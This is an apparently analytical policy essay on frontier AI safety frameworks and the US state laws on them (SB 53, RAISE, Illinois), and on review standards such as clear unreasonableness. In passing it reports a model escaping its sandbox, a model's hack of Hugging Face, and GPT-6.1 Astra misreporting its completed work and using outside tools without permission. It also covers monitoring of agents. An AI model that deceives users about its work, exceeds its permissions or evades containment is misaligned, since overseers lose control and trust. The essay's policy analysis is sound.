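# Can governments overrule an AI developer's risk decisions? Information requirements, review powers and the test of clear unreasonableness

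## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model is safe enough?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and several laws define them by the computing power used in training. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, decides how much danger it may pose to everyone else. Some governments now require developers to explain publicly how they make that decision. It is much less settled whether a public body can overrule a bad decision, and whether it should have that power.

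The danger here is large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) counts as severe any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI lists four routes to such harm: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public, for example to interfere in an election; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

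A risk decision is any choice by a developer that sets how much of this danger others bear. The earliest is whether to begin or continue a training run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for TIME that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a model during tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it published that account in August.

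A developer can also use a model internally, on its own code and research, before releasing it to customers, though release is the decision the public notices. In both cases, the developer chooses safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that track what a model does, and these take resources to run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models were using. The developer also decides whether to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft or publish them for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

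### How a safety framework works

Most leading developers make these decisions under a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The first appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation group METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. California and the European Union have since built such frameworks into law.

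OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet those legal duties, and it keeps the older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, which in places goes further than the law requires.

The company first describes the danger, such as a model that could find flaws in software and write attacks on them faster than defenders can respond. It then tests the model. Before a release, OpenAI runs evaluations that stand in for the real danger, and if the results look worrying, it can add expert testers who try to draw out the worst behaviour. The company treats any one test result as the minimum the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

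The developer then compares the results with a threshold. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model that, with tools, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. There is no formula for deciding whether a model has reached that tier. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" and says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule the possibility out. In August 2026 it reached that conclusion about a forthcoming model named Astra and announced it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

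OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the "High" threshold to have safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In the final step, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

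So the developer sets the safety standards and judges whether it has met them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI "may" seek input from outsiders, but does not require it. OpenAI can also change the framework. Its legal department oversees changes, the board committee sees the material ones, and OpenAI publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days of making it. An amended rule can therefore be in use before anyone outside the company has read the reasons for it.

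A developer can use this freedom to tighten or loosen its rules. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would extend the *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connected this change with Astra's approach to the critical cyber threshold. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found cases where a revision had made a company's commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification.

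The same study is the most detailed assessment of what the frameworks commit developers to. Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, the lowest score was 8%, and the median was 18%. I would not rely heavily on these scores, because they measure written commitments rather than conduct, they date from 2025, and a young field was bound to score poorly against criteria drawn from established industries.

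Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "as appropriate" to their most serious commitments, such as pausing development, and that no company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it will tolerate. They concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decision from its framework, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

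In early September 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI placed the model at its highest threshold for cyber capability and said in the safety overview that it had strengthened the controls against harmful or unauthorised actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI itself judged that, with those controls, the model was safe enough to sell.

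OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and its coding tool, Codex. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was dropping the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

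Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The company gave no new release date and said it would work on the safety of later, more capable models instead. Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds.

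This counts in favour of leaving such decisions with developers, because OpenAI found the fault before any customer did and gave up a product it had planned to ship within weeks. But this is only one case, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so holding back the update cost it less than holding back its only competitive model would have.

It is also unclear which standard the model failed to meet. The loss-of-control tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* describe capabilities, such as evading monitoring, and OpenAI labels most of them exploratory. They set no minimum standard for honesty towards users or for asking permission. Someone outside the company could not have predicted from the framework that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail. They would also have had little basis in the text for objecting if OpenAI had seen the same results and released the model.

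On the day the news broke, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was drafting the framework itself.

### A ladder of public powers

A public body could have anything from no role to the final word in a decision like that one. The possible powers form a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

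1. Publish: the developer must make its framework or its test results public.
2. Report to officials: the developer must tell a public body about matters such as serious incidents.
3. Outside audit: an independent party checks whether the developer did what it said it would.
4. Adequacy review: officials, or a body they recognise, judge whether the precautions are good enough.
5. Order to change: officials can make the developer strengthen its safeguards, or delay or suspend a model.
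6. Licensing: the developer may not release a model, or in some versions train it, until officials approve.

Duties to publish and report are information requirements, which expose a decision to criticism but leave it with the company. An audit adds an independent check, but an auditor who only checks compliance still measures the company against its own rules. An adequacy review applies someone else's standard, but a reviewer without the power to give orders can only offer an opinion. Substantive authority is the legal power to judge a risk decision on its merits and to change, delay or forbid it. An order typically comes once a model exists and may already be in use, whereas a licensing requirement prevents the company from going ahead until it has approval. This difference is decisive for published weights, because an order to withdraw them would come too late.

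Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who Can Say No?*. They define control as requiring identifiable people who can stop an action while stopping it still makes a difference. The ability to warn, audit or publish a report is not enough. They wrote in October 2026 that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They still want to start with publication, because one company can do it alone, as soon as next week, and to add contracts and laws that give outsiders the power to stop an action later. They point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks before statute made it binding.

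### The 90% case

An invented example helps to tell these powers apart. A developer's framework requires safeguards that hold in 99% of tests, but its new model's safeguards hold in 90%. A rival has just released a similar model. The developer lowers the framework's requirement to 90%, truthfully discloses the change and the reason for it, and releases the model.

The change from 99 to 90 percent allows the safeguards to fail in ten tests out of a hundred, where the old rule allowed one. The developer can still argue that people who want dangerous help can already get it from the rival's model, so holding back a second one may protect few of their potential victims, while the company would lose its customers.

 

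However, a second model gives an attacker a second set of safeguards to try to bypass, and these may be weaker than the rival's. If every developer justifies its decisions by pointing to its rivals, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

Parts of the example have real counterparts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across companies.

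The case is awkward for a regulator because the developer has been honest throughout. It published its framework, followed the version in force on the day of release and disclosed the amendment. A careful outsider might still think the release indefensible on the evidence, which raises the question of who, if anyone, could stop it.

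## What can information requirements achieve on their own?

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws specifically for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. A law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats all three as versions of one template. A think-tank comparison, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), summarizes that template as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three laws also let the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework.

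### Whom the laws cover and what developers must disclose

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the protection of unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither California nor New York requires any specific test, so the developer decides which tests its summary is based on.

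Other information goes only to officials. Every three months the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially raises catastrophic risk.

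The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the basis of agreed amendments, and the amending bill replaced that text with a near-copy of SB 53 that omitted the ban (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026).

New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations. The office may demand more information from developers, for instance after an incident, but it cannot set a minimum level of safety. Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the office does not assess the model as a licensing body would.

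The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest, requiring a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may require this to happen on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

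Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the other two states. An audit gives outsiders a reason to believe what a developer says about itself. But as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains, the auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor will therefore report compliance whether the developer set and followed a 90% rule or a 99% rule.

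| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
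| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What a developer can be punished for

The attorney general of each state can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaches its own framework. Penalties also apply to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In Illinois, the attorney general can also sue a developer that skips its audit.

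SB 53 allows a developer to have a weak framework as long as it describes the framework honestly. The Act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards but doesn't set a level for either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that a company could lawfully write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That probably goes a little too far, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and an attorney general could argue that a document stating that the company takes no precautions doesn't qualify. A thin framework with a few real protocols would be much harder to challenge.

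The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, and far less for the leading developers. New York's penalty clause also allows only monetary penalties. Gluck's comparison lists injunctions (court orders to stop or correct a breach) as well, but it used the Assembly version of the amendments. The Senate bill that became law does not include injunctions.

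### The 90% case under SB 53

The developer in the 90% case would owe no penalty under SB 53 for the release, because it lowered its own requirement beforehand and so complied with the framework in force. A change that allows ten times as many failures is surely a "material modification", so the developer must publish it with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue if the justification is missing or dishonest, but not because it is unconvincing.

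Small changes to the story make a large legal difference:

| What the developer does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Lowers the requirement to 90%, releases the model, and publishes the change and its reasons on time | No violation |
| Releases the model while its framework still requires 99% | Breach of its own framework, up to $1 million |
| Lowers the requirement but never publishes its reasons | Failure to publish, up to $1 million |
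| Knowingly tells the public that the safeguards hold in 99% of tests | False statement, up to $1 million |

The public faces the same model with the same safeguards in every row. The penalties depend on the developer's paperwork. Even where the developer has to pay, SB 53 gives no official the power to take the model off the market.

The Act does not settle which version of a developer's framework applies between the day the developer changes it and the day it publishes the change. An attorney general could argue that the published version still applied, and that a developer that released the model at once and published the change three weeks later was therefore in breach. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing the change on the day it releases the model.

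A developer could also voluntarily bind itself. SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the developer will update it. If a company promised in its framework to give a month's public notice before weakening any safeguard, skipping the notice would be a breach. No company has to make that promise, and one that does takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid.

A developer's disclosure duties still apply when a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out information only if people can already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model.

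### The first disputes

The first public accusation came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This coding model was the first OpenAI had placed at its "High" threshold for cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that, at this threshold, the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

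OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. But OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

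The dispute matters beyond this one model because a developer that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A more serious event exposed a different limit in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the narrower approach a mistake. Part of the reason SB 53 did not apply is that its definition of a critical safety incident excludes a cyberattack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion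 in damage, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the Act describes.

Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that his office was also hiring in-house AI experts. It would need them to contest a claim like OpenAI's about autonomy. As of early December 2026, neither dispute was known to have led to a fine under SB 53.

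### Why California started with transparency

California considered much stronger powers before it settled on disclosure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the earlier and broader bill, in 2024. He stressed the need for better evidence in his veto message, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. He then commissioned an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report weighed the advantages and drawbacks of different approaches without endorsing specific policies, according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

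The report's case for transparency starts from the fact that developers run the tests and keep most of the results. Without those results, a legislature may guard against the wrong danger, or wait for proof and act too late. Disclosure produces evidence for later rules without committing the state to a technical standard that could soon be out of date. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature lists other expected gains, including accountability, competition between developers and public trust. It also observes that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent across companies.

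*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described SB 53 as building on the expert report's "trust, but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the law left out the verification. The report had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available. Under SB 53, the group wrote, enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objected that the Act does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on sale.

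The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the critics' complaint about verification. The Midas Project could compare two public documents, but it could not examine the model, and the disagreement was largely about what the model could do. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could at least have seen the unpublished test results. The critics' complaint about missing standards is harder to settle, because the expert report treats disclosure as a way to gather evidence for standards, which leaves open how long to wait before setting them. Anthropic supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is developing so fast that transparency alone is already insufficient.

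Cuéllar has since co-authored a Carnegie Endowment report on the subject, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Can publicity change a decision?

A law that leaves the decision with the developer can still influence it if people who read the disclosures can penalize a bad choice. Customers are the obvious candidates, and the best-known evidence about them comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants after inspections and requiring them to display the grade. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years this was a leading example of disclosure protecting people from harm.

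Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They gathered more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent improvement. Grades may still have done some good, but the hospital figures are no longer evidence of it.

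Disclosure should also work better for restaurants than for AI developers. An official inspects the kitchen and grades every restaurant on the same scale, whereas SB 53 largely lets each developer write its own safety rules. Diners who ignore a bad grade risk getting ill themselves, but a company that buys a coding model is unlikely to be the victim if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay for better safeguards. Customers will probably care more about faults that hurt them directly, such as the dishonesty about completed work that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

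Investors have mixed incentives. They lose money if a developer has to pay for a disaster, but they gain if it releases a model before its rivals. The state penalties are too small to change that calculation, so investors would put pressure on a developer only if they expected large lawsuits or lost business.

Published frameworks let readers compare developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that seven developers disclosed risk thresholds, while xAI and Midjourney were among those that did not. A legal duty to publish matters most for companies like these, since the more open ones were already publishing.

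Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They gave a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that matched the best existing practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

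Going by these numbers, publicity could work by letting people compare developers. A developer cannot easily call a precaution impractical when a competitor has already committed to it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Their own study cannot test this, and it offers some contrary evidence, since several companies weakened their commitments in documents that anyone could read. The study also found that outsiders struggled to tell sensible revisions from backsliding because companies did not explain their changes. SB 53 now requires them to give reasons, which should make a change like the one in the 90% case easier to criticise.

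Staff can raise concerns before a release, when a warning is most useful. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even when their employer has broken no rule. A member of the safety team in the 90% case could go to the attorney general. The Act would let the attorney general pass the report to the legislature, the governor or federal officials, but not stop the release. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, so a warning might reach someone who can act on it.

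Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of protected employees and weakened other safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and in the 90% case there is none to report. This is a serious weakness because, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* predicted before the bill passed, catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak up.

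Journalists and watchdog groups can work from published documents, as the Midas Project did when its complaint made OpenAI defend its reading in public. They have far less information when a model stays inside the company. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues found that companies disclose how far they have handed AI research over to AI agents voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. Figures that Anthropic chose to publish imply that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries on internal use, but these are exempt from public records requests.

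Lawsuits could cost developers much more than the state fines. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*, SB 53 would not make it easier to sue over harm, and the New York and Illinois laws create no private right to sue for violations. But Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If someone used the 90% model to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers would surely show the jury the old 99% rule. The developer would point to its rival's framework, and this defense would be stronger if the whole industry had lowered its requirements. The court would usually hear these arguments after people had been hurt.

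Information requirements have had their most visible effect on later legislation. New York and Illinois followed SB 53 closely, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Some early supporters now want more than disclosure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backed transparency laws in 2025 and has since called for "more serious and binding regulation". CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Bonta and a state senator introduced a California bill late in 2026 that would slow AI development and strengthen its guardrails. These developments are difficult to attribute entirely to disclosure, because the Hugging Face hack also changed the politics, and SB 53 did not require that incident to be reported.

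Legislation is also slow compared with the release of a model. California's first official summary of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. A developer that published the weights of its 90% model on the day the Act took effect would have done so a year before that summary was due, and could never recall them.

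## When is a developer's decision clearly unreasonable?

An official with the power to stop the release in the 90% case would need a standard for using it. Disagreement with the developer is too weak a ground, because nearly every frontier model release has careful critics. Requiring proof that people will die would be too strict, because nobody can supply it in advance. A test of clear unreasonableness lies between the two. A decision fails the test if it is so poorly supported that no careful developer with the same evidence could have defended it. No statute uses that definition, but courts have applied similar tests to government decisions for decades.

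The relevant evidence is what the developer had when it decided, plus anything a careful developer would have gathered first. If only the evidence it had counted, a company could protect itself by skipping any test whose result it feared.

### Mistakes, gambles and broken promises

A decision can turn out badly without being unreasonable. Suppose outside experts spend a month attacking a model's safeguards and fail to get past them, the developer releases the model, and someone then finds a method nobody had thought of. The developer made a mistake, but a careful company could have made it too. A company that releases an untested model has made an indefensible decision even if no harm follows.

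A decision can also be risky but defensible. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber threshold and sold it with strengthened controls. Another company might have waited for better controls. If a careful developer could argue for either course, a reviewer applying this test would leave the choice with OpenAI.

Breaking a safety framework is different from making a clearly unreasonable decision. A developer that promises safeguards that hold in 99% of tests, then releases a model whose safeguards hold in 98.9%, has broken its commitment but may not have added any noticeable danger. A developer with an undemanding framework can also follow it fully and still release a model when doing so is indefensible.

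The legal standard closest to clear unreasonableness is negligence, the ordinary ground for suing someone over an accident. A negligence claim normally comes after the harm, and the victim has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that current US law makes AI developers liable only if they skip well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A company that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability when someone bypassed its safeguards. On that account, a young industry with few established precautions faces little risk of liability. But courts can require more than an industry's customary precautions. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most of the industry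 did without them.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability, requiring a developer to pay for harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Victims could sue, alone or in class actions, for up to six years after discovering the injury. This liability would give developers a financial reason to be careful before a release, but no official would have to judge the release beforehand.

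Laws against recklessly endangering people or creating a public nuisance can apply before anyone dies. They are probably the closest existing law comes to banning clearly unreasonable releases. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, concluded after several conversations that the bar for bringing such a case in the United States seems quite high.

### Two kinds of reviewer

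In a review on the merits, the reviewer reads the developer's evidence, decides what it would have done, and blocks the release if the developer chose differently. Under a deferential test such as "clearly unreasonable", the reviewer accepts that the same evidence may support several answers and steps in only when the developer's answer is outside that range.

The English model for this test comes from a 1947 case about a cinema. The local authority in Wednesbury, a town in the Midlands, had allowed the cinema to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, even with an adult. The owner challenged the condition and lost. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, held that a court could not strike down a decision merely because it disagreed. The decision had to be "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". He gave the example of an authority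 dismissing a teacher for having red hair. He also considered an authority at fault if it ignored something relevant or relied on something irrelevant.

American courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, and they concentrate on the agency's reasoning. The leading case, from 1983, concerned a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency scrapped the rule because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court also listed other faults that make a decision arbitrary, including an explanation that runs counter to the evidence.

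The reasoning in the airbag case applies well to AI. A reviewer could ask a developer whether it considered spending another month on the safeguards or limiting the release to vetted customers. A developer that never considered either would struggle to defend its decision, even if its final choice was tolerable. A careful reviewer would then return the decision to the developer for better reasons before considering a longer ban.

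However, both tests were developed to control public bodies. An English court deferred to the Wednesbury authority partly because Parliament had given that authority the choice, and its members answered to voters. The case for deferring to OpenAI is weaker because no legislature chose it to decide how much danger other people should bear, and it profits from the releases it approves. Expertise still supports deference, since the developer usually knows its model better than any reviewer does. A company also has property and a freedom to trade that a public body lacks, and a state normally has to justify restricting them.

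Company law has its own form of deference, the business judgment rule, under which US courts rarely second-guess directors who acted in good faith and informed themselves properly. But the rule mainly protects directors against their own shareholders, who chose to invest, whereas the people a frontier model endangers did not choose to take on that risk.

Public bodies also have to record their reasons, which a reviewing court then reads. A developer would need a similar record. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation helps overseers and also reduces responsible companies' legal exposure. Without a record, even a careful developer would struggle to show that its decision was defensible at the time.

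It also matters whom the court defers to. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill its sponsors have since revised, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. A court could cancel the final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or unlawful, so the court would defer to the Secretary, not the developer. The developer would get a hearing run by the Secretary's own department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But a developer has a real margin for judgement only if the law also limits the grounds on which the Secretary may act.

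### Reasonable care, unreasonable risk and imminent danger

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a stricter standard than clear unreasonableness. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, which is the language of ordinary negligence. A late amendment had replaced "reasonable assurance" with this phrase. The bill would also have banned the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A court could have found against a developer for falling short of ordinary care without finding its decision indefensible.

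Supporters of California's SB 1047 considered it mild. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". One comment in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, about an early draft, warned that much would depend on how "unreasonable" was interpreted, and complained that chainsaw makers have no comparable duty to deal with obvious misuse. But a chainsaw can injure only a few people at a time, and accident records show how often that happens.

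The veto is weak evidence about whether a reasonable-care standard would have worked. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) attributes the controversy to new liability for developers, a compulsory shutdown capability, a duty on cloud companies to monitor their customers, and a fixed computing threshold. Later state bills moved towards transparency partly in response.

New York's RAISE Act was the exception among the leading bills of 2025 because the version passed in June prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer would have broken the rule only if the risk was unreasonable, so Gluck is wrong to call the ban "strict liability".

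The ban was also narrower than it looks. Harm done by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Catastrophic misuse is improbable almost by definition, so a developer could have admitted a one-in-a-thousand chance that terrorists would use its model and still denied that this was a probable consequence of releasing it.

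Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban and lowered the harm threshold to 50 people. They also dropped the language about substantial factors and probable consequences, as Gluck notes. New York therefore has a wider definition of danger but no power to stop a release because of it.

Many of the 2026 proposals focus on how imminent the danger is. Anthropic alone used several wordings. In June, it wrote that government should be able to block models posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". By October, it was circulating a draft federal bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge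 in Washington would decide. Later that month, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models posing a "serious risk", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

These phrases would produce different results. A model that helps someone develop a pathogen over two years may pose a serious risk today without posing an imminent one. Imminence also doesn't depend on how well the developer reasoned. If criminals find a way past a company's safeguards, an emergency order may be necessary even though the company's original decision was reasonable. Publishing the weights of an untested model whose dangers will take years to appear is clearly unreasonable, but the danger is not obviously imminent.

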